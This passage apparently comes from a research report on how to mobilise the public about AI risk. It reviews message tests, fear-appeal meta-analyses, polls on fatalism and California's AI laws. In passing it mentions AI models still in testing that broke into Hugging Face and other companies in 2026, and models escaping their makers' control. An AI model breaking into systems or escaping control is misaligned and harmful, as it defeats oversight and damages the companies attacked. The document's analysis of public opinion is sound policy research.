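Campaigners also need experiments that ask people to do something. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, proposed one in its Manifund funding pitch, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The experiment would show people different harms from AI and record both what they intended to do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

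*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results of a March 2026 trial. A lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of several harms, and scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

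This is the best experimental evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, and it appeared after they wrote. Readers were assigned messages at random, so the low score can't be due to extinction attracting a different kind of reader. The result is also consistent with the Zurich experiments and with Johanna's, because a message about extinction can do better than no message, which is what a control group tests, and still do worse than a message about polluted rivers.

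These numbers are scores on an index, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that environmental damage moved seven times as many people. The petition figure covers all participants, whichever harm they had read about.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Johanna's readers were more likely to support a pause if they felt afraid, so fear may change what people think should happen without making them act. But neither researcher assigned emotions at random, and people who already sign petitions may simply be angrier about many things.

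The trial was a poor guide to protest turnout in London later that year. PauseAI's November rally drew about 1,000 people, more than the march about present harms. One reason may be that the trial came before the break-ins and resignations of the summer and autumn. Another is that an experiment measures how a message affects the average reader, while a protest needs only a few unusual ones. Suppose an extinction message turned one reader in a thousand into a marcher and had no effect on the rest. A campaign that reached a million people would bring 1,000 protesters to Whitehall, about as many as PauseAI had in November. In the largest Zurich experiment, with about 1,200 people in each group, the same message would produce about one marcher, too small an effect for a statistical test to detect.

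Johanna's figures may reflect this kind of effect, since the share of people who rated the risk extremely high more than quadrupled. There could also be one that the Social Change Lab's index doesn't show. To find out, researchers would have to run a trial with tens of thousands of readers, or offer people something so demanding that only committed people would accept it, such as a place on a coach to a march.

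### After the questionnaire, and after a reply

None of the studies described here shows that an effect lasts for weeks. Hoes and Gilardi excluded their earlier participants from their later experiments, so they never asked anyone twice. Johanna asked people whether they would talk about AI risk in the next six months but didn't check whether they had. Kestin and Soares handed out their second survey before the audience left.

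The closest thing to evidence of a lasting effect comes from a question that the Existential Risk Observatory has asked different samples since December 2022. Respondents list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and the Observatory counts those who mention AI unprompted. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not, according to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The share of Americans counted was 7% in early 2023 and 12% in the middle of that year, according to a comment by Otto on Johanna's post. It later reached 24%, and the Observatory put it at 34% in a more recent update.

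With samples of around 300 people, each of those figures could be off by several points, but a rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance. Many people evidently remember the idea that AI could end humanity well enough to mention it unprompted. They may have got it from films, chatbots and the news as much as from any campaign. The question also measures awareness rather than concern, and YouGov found about the same level of concern in 2026 as in 2023.

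Those two trends may have arisen because each warning raises concern for an hour or a week before it fades. Every experiment would then find an effect while the polls stayed flat. It is also possible that the effects last, but most people either never see the messages or hear an opposing one soon afterwards. A researcher could cheaply test which explanation is right by surveying the same participants again a month later.

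The other big gap in this research is the effect of opposing messages. Americans who hear that AI might kill everyone will also hear Trump and some scientists dismiss the idea. The closest any of these studies came to a real argument was at Harvard, where Kestin put objections to Soares, including that today's language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Most newcomers still left more worried, but the experts, who may have been better able to judge the objections, did not. Kestin was also a courteous host who wasn't trying to win, and a lobbying campaign would be harsher. A simple experiment could test the effect by having some people read only the warning, some only the reply, some both and some neither.

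### Can the public take the message in?

In these experiments in the United States and Britain, people who read five headlines or one article about existential risk became somewhat more worried than the control group. In Johanna's study, they were also readier to support a pause and to talk about the danger. This suggests that the average person can follow the argument and give it some weight. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people push the thought of extinction away or fail to grasp it, but if that were generally true, the readers should have been no more worried than the control group.

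Readers think extinction is less likely than present harms, and in Johanna's study they found the frightening article less credible. So part of the problem may be that people don't believe the warnings, and belief depends on events as well as wording. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the break-in at Hugging Face, and only after that to catastrophe.

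Focus groups like these have no control group, so they can't show that the order matters. But their story includes a real case of AI agents getting out of their makers' control, which none of the experiments of 2023 and 2024 could include. People in those experiments had to accept the danger without such an example, so the small effects may understate what the same warning does to someone who has already heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

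## Do messages about jobs and children move people more?

In an October 2025 test, Americans who had to choose between short messages about AI picked the ones about jobs and children as the most likely to make them act. Messages about extinction came last. Jobs also ranked well ahead of extinction in two other studies. However, nobody in the October test had to act on the message they picked, and focus groups suggest that many people treat a threat to their job as a private problem. It is even less certain that laws against near-term harms would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

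### How the message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test online on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. They recruited 1,063 Americans through five survey panels and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They kept all 18 similar in length so that longer messages wouldn't have an advantage.

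Pollsters call the method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. From each set of four, the person picked the message most likely and the message least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Suppose the bus driver in Ohio took part. Her first question shows her four messages, about layoffs, chatbots befriending children, bioweapons and extinction. She picks the one about children as most likely to make her act and the one about extinction as least likely. She doesn't rate the other two, and moves on to another four. By the end she has seen each message about three times, alongside different ones.

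Making her choose avoids the weakness of rating questions, which let people call nearly everything important.

The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. The 1,063 people each answered 15 questions with four messages per question, so messages appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,540 times each. To illustrate with invented counts, a message that people picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.11. A message they picked as best 500 times and as worst 1,300 times would score about −0.23.

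Every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so the 18 scores average about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition. One theme would still come first if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

### Jobs came first, but people rarely made them political

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the theme works regardless of the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score.

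Much of the mental health theme's poor result came from a single message, a first-person line about an AI that was "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Since one message can shift an average that much, the three messages about existential risk may not fairly represent what a campaign could write on the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

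Existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results are less uniform. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, which is still a weak result. Most of the people at PauseAI's rally in November 2026 were young, so the average across all adults may understate how well the message works with people likely to march.

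People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those over 65 to messages about children and jobs. Women liked the messages about children more than men did, and people without children ranked that theme second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Jobs did best in a test of which themes would make people act, but the focus groups suggest that the theme may be a poor way to get people to act together. Participants cared deeply about work, and often talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. But they rarely connected the threat to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. For example, a warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace him might spend his evenings on a refrigeration course instead of at a union meeting.

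British parents also seem to cope privately. *AI and the Future of Work* (The Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026) found that in April 2026, 69% of British adults were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, and half of parents with children under 30 were worried about their child's career. Among parents of 11- to 29-year-olds, 31% had talked to their child about it and 29% had encouraged them to consider a safer career. These parents may also join a campaign, but giving career advice is something they can do without one.

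Nobody can avoid extinction by retraining, so a person who believes the warning can only press for collective action or do nothing. This may be an advantage of the extinction message that a ranking of themes can't measure.

Children may be a better campaign theme than jobs. Parents can limit their own child's AI use, as 26% of the British parents had done, but they can't redesign a chatbot. In the American focus groups, participants kept returning to Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Both cases involve a company that campaigners can blame and a product that legislators can regulate.

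### What the ranking can't show

The test had no control group, so it could rank the messages but not show whether the extinction message had any effect. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people sign a petition without reading any message, and 30 sign after reading about jobs. If 25 sign after reading about extinction, both messages work and a campaign could reasonably use either. If only 10 sign, the extinction message has no effect. A ranking could put jobs first and extinction last in both cases. Controlled experiments and the before-and-after survey by Kestin and Soares suggest that the extinction message does change some beliefs.

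People can also misjudge what would persuade them. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a series of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants first rated many short public health messages, several of them as significantly more persuasive than a control message. These differences mostly disappeared when the researchers tested four messages by giving each to a different group. All four made people more willing to follow the guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

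Messages about AI might follow the same pattern, with those about jobs and those about extinction each making people a little more willing to act. But the COVID messages were different ways of making the same request, while messages about jobs and extinction describe different dangers, so the AI messages are more likely to differ in their effects.

Relying on intentions is a smaller weakness than it may seem. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies and finds that the relative effects of messages are very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If a jobs message raised people's intention to sign a petition more than an extinction message did, it would probably also produce more signatures. But those studies measured the effects of messages on intentions, whereas MaxDiff asks people to compare four messages and guess which would affect them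 most. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that liking a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitude.

It isn't entirely clear what the participants thought they were judging. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the choice in one place as what would make people likely to act and in another as what participants found most compelling, but people can find a message compelling without acting on it.

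Averaging also hides how much a message divides people, which matters to organisers. A message ranked first in 1,000 choices and last in another 1,000 scores zero, the same as a message nobody picked either way. A movement that needs a few committed people should much prefer the divisive message.

The researchers also had a stake in the result. Three months before the test, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had said that the public was ready to mobilise over families, relationships and work. The foundation's founder compared five groups of people to "tinder-dry" parts of a forest, where one scandal could start a blaze. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the researchers did at least try to check their views against evidence.

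They were right not to rely on professional instinct. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. So expertise in communications doesn't guarantee that they chose good messages to represent extinction, either.

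A better test would be a survey experiment that counted signatures or donations. American political campaigns already run advertising experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents on a single testing platform. An AI campaign with a moderate budget could afford to run one such experiment.

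### What other comparisons find

Also in October 2025, *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the results alongside those of the October message test and the British trial of March 2026, which gave each person one danger to read about.

| Study | What it measured | Jobs | Extinction or superintelligence | Top theme |
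|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message would make people act | 1st of 6 | 6th of 6 | Jobs |
| Travis M. | Concern | 4th of 16 | 13th of 16 | Misinformation |
| British trial | Willingness to act, as an index | 58 | 14 | Environmental damage (100) |

Jobs ranked ahead of extinction in all three studies, even though their methods differed and the British trial covered a different country. The October result is therefore unlikely to be just a product of MaxDiff. The British trial is the strongest support because it assigned messages at random. But it also suggests that the October test left out the best theme, the environment, which none of the test's 18 messages covered.

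The ranking by Travis M. mixes everyday and remote harms rather than placing all the everyday ones at the top. The three biggest concerns were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Concentration of power came fifth and autonomous weapons sixth, ahead of biased decisions and cheating with AI at school. The top three all involve people using AI against other people, which was also the bigger worry in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026.

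Loss of control also ranked higher when it was described as a gradual process. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", in which machines make more of society's decisions, came seventh, while superintelligence came thirteenth, although both involve people losing their say over the future. The exact places don't mean much, because neighbouring items were often too close to separate statistically.

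Relationships with AI came 15th in Travis M.'s ranking, below superintelligence and above only the suffering of AI systems, which doesn't fit the advice to talk about relationships. Seismic Foundation had found more people concerned about AI replacing human relationships (60%) than about mass unemployment (57%). Trippenbach and colleagues combine "Children & Relationships" into one promising theme, but their message test covered only children. Adults' romances with chatbots may worry people much less than a teenager's death does. Travis M. didn't ask about harm to children, so his ranking can't confirm or contradict the message test, in which children came second.

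Personal relevance may also matter less than campaigners assume. In the same study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. People don't seem to need a personal stake to worry about AI, though they may need one to give up their free time to act on that worry.

The same gap appears with jobs. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The figure is a record, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). Gallup's August telephone poll of 1,200 people included 507 employed adults (Gallup, 2026), so the rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

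A jobs message therefore has a growing audience, but nearly three quarters of workers don't fear for their own jobs. Many may still worry about their children's work or about the economy, as most British adults do. The poll was taken before Coxon's resignation in September, when extinction got far more attention, so it can't show which theme gained more over the year. Researchers would have to repeat the message test to find out.

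### A warning about electricity

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a message about a near-term harm against no message. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read about AI's environmental benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and two read about its drawbacks, including electricity use rivaling that of whole countries. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

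The negative text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points, from an already high 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a rise and used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the expected direction. Under the more common two-sided test, the result would just miss statistical significance. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

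Support for regulation may have had little room to grow in this experiment. Anyone campaigning on jobs or children faces a similar problem, because most Americans already want more regulation of AI. Making them care enough to act is harder, and the experiment didn't measure that. It also didn't test a message about extinction, so it can't show whether extinction persuades people more than the danger it tested.

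People in the study who read about electricity and emissions lowered their ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, even though the text didn't address that question. A complaint about one problem can apparently make people more suspicious of the technology as a whole, which is part of what Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

### The two groups they would approach first

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend whom to approach. In the five-country survey of June 2025, respondents placed themselves on 15 sliding scales, each between two opposed statements. The researchers statistically combined related answers and sorted people into 20 groups with similar views. They singled out five groups that were more willing than average to take civic action and were either worried about AI or expected it to affect their jobs, and the paper concentrates on two of these.

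An estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries are "Tech-Positive Urbanites." They tend to be well educated and have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They like AI and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money or mentor their children. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they go to protests much more often.

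"World Guardians" number an estimated 31.2 million. They are generally better off, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry about climate change and about how future generations will fare with AI. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

A jobs message seems well suited to the Urbanites, but less clearly suited to the World Guardians, the larger group. World Guardians don't feel that their own jobs are especially vulnerable, and they care about problems well beyond their own lives. The paper reports that they see AI's existential risks as adding to the others that society faces. A warning about humanity's future might work at least as well on them as one about layoffs.

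Nobody has tested that. The message test used a separate sample of Americans, and its published results cover groups such as women, Trump voters and people without children, but not these two segments. The researchers also chose the segments partly because their members vote, march and sign petitions more than average. Such people should be easier to recruit for almost any cause, so it makes sense to approach them first, but their political activity doesn't show which message about AI they would respond to.

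### Would rules for chatbots restrain a superintelligence?

The case for starting with near-term harms depends on the idea that rules adopted to address one danger will also limit others. Trippenbach and colleagues expect parents, workers and other groups to press politicians over different complaints until acting is politically safer than refusing. The resulting rules on testing, audits, liability and whistleblowers would then help against catastrophic risks too.

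The first step, in which separate worries add up, has some support. Travis M. found that concern about each of the 16 problems was positively correlated with concern about every other one, at 0.48 on average (zero would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People worried about jobs therefore tend to worry about superintelligence too, so a coalition wouldn't have to persuade its members to care about an entirely new subject.

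The second step depends on how legislators write the rules. Whistleblower protection would carry over best, because the same law could cover an engineer who reports a dangerous toy and one who reports that a model has tried to escape its makers' control. Audits would help if auditors could examine the models a company uses internally, but much less if they could see only products on sale.

A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether a model can break into another company's computers. A regulator could use the same legal power to delay a release in both cases, but it would need different tests. Delaying a release might also come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face and other companies in the summer of 2026 were still being tested, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

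Liability has a different gap. The prospect of paying damages gives a company good reason to prevent suicides and break-ins. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A developer that expects to survive most outcomes and can't pay for the worst one therefore has too little financial reason to avoid it.

The main objection, which Trippenbach and colleagues raise themselves, is that campaigns may never lead to audits or liability. Age limits, parental controls or warning labels could calm the public without creating a regulator that can handle larger problems. A legislator who has voted for a chatbot law can also tell worried constituents that she has dealt with AI.

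### Two laws in California

California passed laws on both kinds of danger within two weeks in 2025. On 29 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. On 13 October he signed Senate Bill 243, which covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

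The chatbot law fits the objection fairly well. It requires neither independent audits nor safety testing before release, and the break reminders it requires have no bearing on loss of control. It does let injured people sue the company, one of the broader measures on the spillover list, but only for violations of rules about companion chatbots. On the same day, despite public anger over teenagers' deaths, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless companies could rule out certain harms.

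California's catastrophic-risk law came before its chatbot law. This is also a problem for the theory of Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that mobilisation around everyday harms is necessary for governing catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk law followed an expert report that the governor had commissioned and a failed attempt at a tougher bill the year before. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that the law is mild, relying mostly on disclosure, and that experts without a movement behind them should expect mild laws. One state's experience over a few weeks can't settle the question, and a later legislature could still build on either law.

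Campaigners can avoid depending on spillover by choosing a remedy that covers both kinds of danger. Irreplaceable did this in October 2026 by demanding a freeze on AI development. A nurse who joined because of her job would have supported the same measure as someone afraid of superintelligence. But a freeze is much harder to win than a break reminder, and a parent who only wants safer chatbots may think it goes too far.

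## Does fear of extinction make people give up or look away?

Fear of extinction alone probably doesn't make people give up or look away. A review of 248 samples, mostly from health research, found that frightening messages usually moved people a little in the intended direction. The messages had about twice the effect when they also assured people that a remedy would work or that they could carry it out. Most warnings of extinction give ordinary readers little such assurance, which is a likelier reason for inaction than the one Trippenbach and colleagues put first, that people avoid reminders of death. But nearly all the evidence comes from other topics, and hardly anyone has measured fatalism about AI, the belief that the outcome is settled whatever one does.

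### How Witte's model works

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by presenting a threat, like the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. People sometimes respond by protecting themselves from the message instead of from the danger. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach identified three such reactions in 1953: people stop paying attention, become hostile to whoever is warning them, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message and playing down the threat.

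Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain why some fear appeals fail. In her extended parallel process model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. Only if the threat seems serious do they go on to judge whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

| Threat seems | Efficacy seems | Likely response |
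|---|---|---|
| Low | Not considered | Ignore the message |
| High | High | Act to reduce the danger |
| High | Low | Reduce the fear, by denial or avoidance |

Suppose a woman reads that radon, a radioactive gas, may be building up in her basement. If she owns the house and a fan would clear the gas, she calls a contractor. If she rents and the landlord refuses to act, she can't reduce the gas, so she may ease her fear by deciding that the danger is exaggerated or by no longer reading about radon. For this reason, ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that a frightening health message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

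### A warning of extinction, one judgement at a time

When the bus driver in Ohio hears Hinton's warning, she can easily judge how severe the threat is, because nothing could be worse than everyone dying. Its likelihood is harder to judge, since experts disagree and she has never seen an AI do anything like it. If she finds the idea far-fetched, the model predicts that she will ignore the warning.

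People who believe the warning need a remedy. The one-sentence statement of 2023 didn't offer one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more helpful because it gives readers a treaty to demand and a march to join, but its own argument makes the treaty look unachievable. The book argues that any group anywhere could kill everyone by building a superintelligence. That makes the threat frightening, but it also means every country capable of building one would have to agree to stop and keep its word.

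Someone who fears extinction from AI could write to her senator, so in a narrow sense her self-efficacy is high. But one letter achieves almost nothing unless thousands of other people write too, whereas a vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does. Her doubt about the letter is a fairly accurate judgement rather than a psychological defence, and every mass campaign has to overcome it. Someone opposing a local data centre has an easier time because she can count the votes she needs on the planning board.

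People who find the danger far-fetched look the same from outside as people who are too frightened and helpless to think about it, because neither group joins anything. Under Witte's model, a stronger warning might help with people who aren't worried, but it would make those who feel helpless look away even more. Campaigners can't learn the size of each group from a poll that asks only about concern, or from a count of marchers.

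Campaigners also risk attributing too much scepticism to denial. If they assume that every sceptic is secretly terrified, no response can prove them wrong, because they will take both agreement and disagreement as confirmation. Some people have heard the argument for extinction risk and think it is weak, as some experts do. To show that sceptics are in denial, researchers would need evidence that the same people become less dismissive once they have a remedy they believe in.

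### What experiments on fear appeals have found

The most comprehensive test of fear appeals in general is *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015). It combines 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people in total. Every study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

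On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the typical person who saw it ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but clearly above zero. The table shows how it varied, with 95% confidence intervals to indicate how uncertain each average is.

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | Range | Samples |
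|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

An efficacy statement assures people that the recommended action works, that they can do it, or both. Fear appeals without one had about half the effect of those with one, but they did not backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals did more harm than good on average. This counts against the strong claim that frightening people makes them give up.

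Too much fear did not seem to be a problem either. In the 21 samples where researchers compared a moderately frightening message with a very frightening one, the two worked about equally well. If that holds for AI, warning that "everyone dies" would work about as well as a milder warning. But the estimate is imprecise, so either kind of message could in fact work better.

The gap between one-time and repeated actions may matter more to a movement. People sign a statement once, but volunteers have to keep turning up. If fear is better at producing single acts, a campaign based on it should collect many more signatures than volunteers, as the AI campaigns have. But people sign more readily than they volunteer in any campaign. Tannenbaum and colleagues also caution that they can't be sure what caused the gap, because the studies differed in many ways besides the action they recommended.

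Messages that stressed only a threat's severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that stressed people's personal risk did change behaviour. Warnings of extinction are as strong as possible on severity but much weaker on personal risk, because many people doubt the disaster will ever happen.

This evidence applies only imperfectly to superintelligence. Most of the samples concerned health, and more than half consisted of university students. Researchers checked in only 71 samples whether the message had frightened anyone.

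### Is a missing remedy harmless?

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a smaller review, found less support for using fear without efficacy. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, which left six studies. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31, but had no effect when efficacy was low.

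Raising efficacy also changed behaviour only when the threat was high, and then the effect was large (0.71). Many critics of extinction warnings overlook this. People who don't feel threatened have no reason to use a remedy, however easy it is, so a campaign that replaced all its warnings with instructions might do no better.

The two reviews disagree about whether fear has any effect by itself, but they define "by itself" differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. A smoker who reads a message without one may still have a remedy in mind, because he already knows that quitting would reduce his risk. Peters and colleagues selected studies that deliberately set efficacy high or low. A reader of an extinction warning is closer to the low-efficacy groups than to the smoker, because very few people already know what they could do about superintelligence.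 The average effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement is therefore probably too high an estimate for an AI warning that gives no remedy.

The reviews also measured different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, whereas Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is harder to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and both groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

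Individual warnings can backfire even if warnings don't backfire on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of refusing vaccines, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps the pictures made people worry about children's health in general, including about vaccines. A warning about AI could also backfire if it made readers think the technology was so powerful that their own country had to build it first.

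Experts still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) concludes that information about coping, especially anything that makes people feel capable, matters more than information about the threat. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) uses Witte's model to analyse fear of AI. It acknowledges that tests have found no clear proof of the model, but says researchers agree that both threat and coping matter for persuasion.

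### Does the climate movement show that fear fails?

Campaigners who advise against warnings of extinction often point to climate change, which is also a huge problem that no individual can solve. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) studied how people respond to pictures and other icons of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention well but were generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. Non-threatening images connected to everyday emotions and concerns worked best.

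That result resembles what happened after the AI warnings of 2023, which made front pages but led to no mass protests. It also seems to support the advice to start with jobs and children. But fear had a small positive effect in the 13 samples on the environment and society in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, so the climate research is mixed.

Whether gloomy messages seem to work depends largely on what researchers measure. In a later experiment across 63 countries, a gloomy climate message was the best of those tested at getting people to share information, but none of the messages got people to put more effort into a tree-planting task. Sharing a post can still help a movement, because it may reach one of the few people who would march.

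Some people have also responded to fear of extinction by protesting. Extinction Rebellion, which has "extinction" in its name, gained enough experience of street protest to help organise a march about AI. It gave frightened people somewhere to go and something to do. But this doesn't show that fear would recruit an average person.

Fatalism is easy to confuse with denial in climate politics too, because both can lead people to do nothing. More evidence of the danger might persuade someone who thinks warming isn't serious, but it would only confirm the view of someone who thinks it is too late to act. An AI campaigner who quotes a 95% chance of extinction takes a similar risk, because a listener could reasonably conclude that the outcome is almost settled.

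### How fatalistic are people about AI?

Fatalism about AI could mean at least three beliefs: that nobody can stop or redirect its development, that governments can't regulate it, or that nothing one does oneself will matter. A person can hold one without the others. She may think, for example, that Congress could stop the companies but that her writing to Congress would make no difference.

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public directly whether AI development can still be stopped. The nearest result is from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 American adults, in which, according to Futurism, 67% believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. Some of them may have meant that nobody could prevent a disaster, and others only that nobody could predict all the effects, which is true of most inventions and no reason to give up.

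There is better evidence about confidence in government. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Fox News surveys in which 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI. The three-point fall could easily be chance, though the article treats it as growing doubt. Most voters already lacked confidence in 2023, soon after the first big warnings, so years of further warnings can't be the main cause of their doubt.

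Many people doubt the government but still want it to act on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, and 65%, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Fox News found 36% were confident that the government can regulate AI properly. If that figure also holds for Annenberg's respondents, at least 29% of Americans (65% minus 36%) want more regulation but lack that confidence.

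People who want rules but don't trust Congress to write them might conclude that the cause is lost, or that only a large protest will make Congress act. Distrust of those in power has led many people to protest. A low opinion of government is therefore a poor measure of whether people think protest works.

In a German survey, people who feared losing control of AI were more likely to want stricter rules for it. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, a month after the one-sentence extinction statement. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, an estimated 48% said the European Union's planned AI rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

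The respondents who most feared losing control were also the most interested in stricter rules, the opposite of what we would expect if fear made people give up. The survey can't show that fear caused this interest, because people may be afraid because they think the rules are weak. Only 23% had heard of the EU rules before the interview, so many were probably giving a first impression. About 90% of all respondents wanted some legal requirements for AI, which left little room for fear to raise support for regulation in general.

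One German result fits the opposite view. Cremaschi and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate the attitudes of typical groups, and fear of losing control was highest among older people and those with little interest in AI. Perhaps some of these people were so frightened that they avoided the subject. But it is at least as likely that the lack of interest came first, and AI seemed more frightening because it was unfamiliar.

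*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to testing whether belief in a remedy matters. In its 2023 survey data from 1,099 Americans, trust in government to control AI and the risks people saw in the technology both predicted support for slowing development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government more were more supportive, as one would expect if people prefer remedies they think someone can deliver.

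Kestin and Soares report that after Soares's talk, 96% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, slightly more than before. This is a small hint that people who come to think extinction is likely rarely conclude that there is no point in trying to prevent it, although agreeing with a statement is easy.

These surveys measure only opinions, and none tracks whether people who think AI is unstoppable sign petitions, donate or march less than others. Pollsters could learn a lot by asking, in a regular survey, whether people think public pressure could change how companies develop AI and whether they have taken any action on the issue in the past year. Until they do, any claim about whether the public has become fatalistic about AI is a guess.

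### Do people avoid thinking about death?

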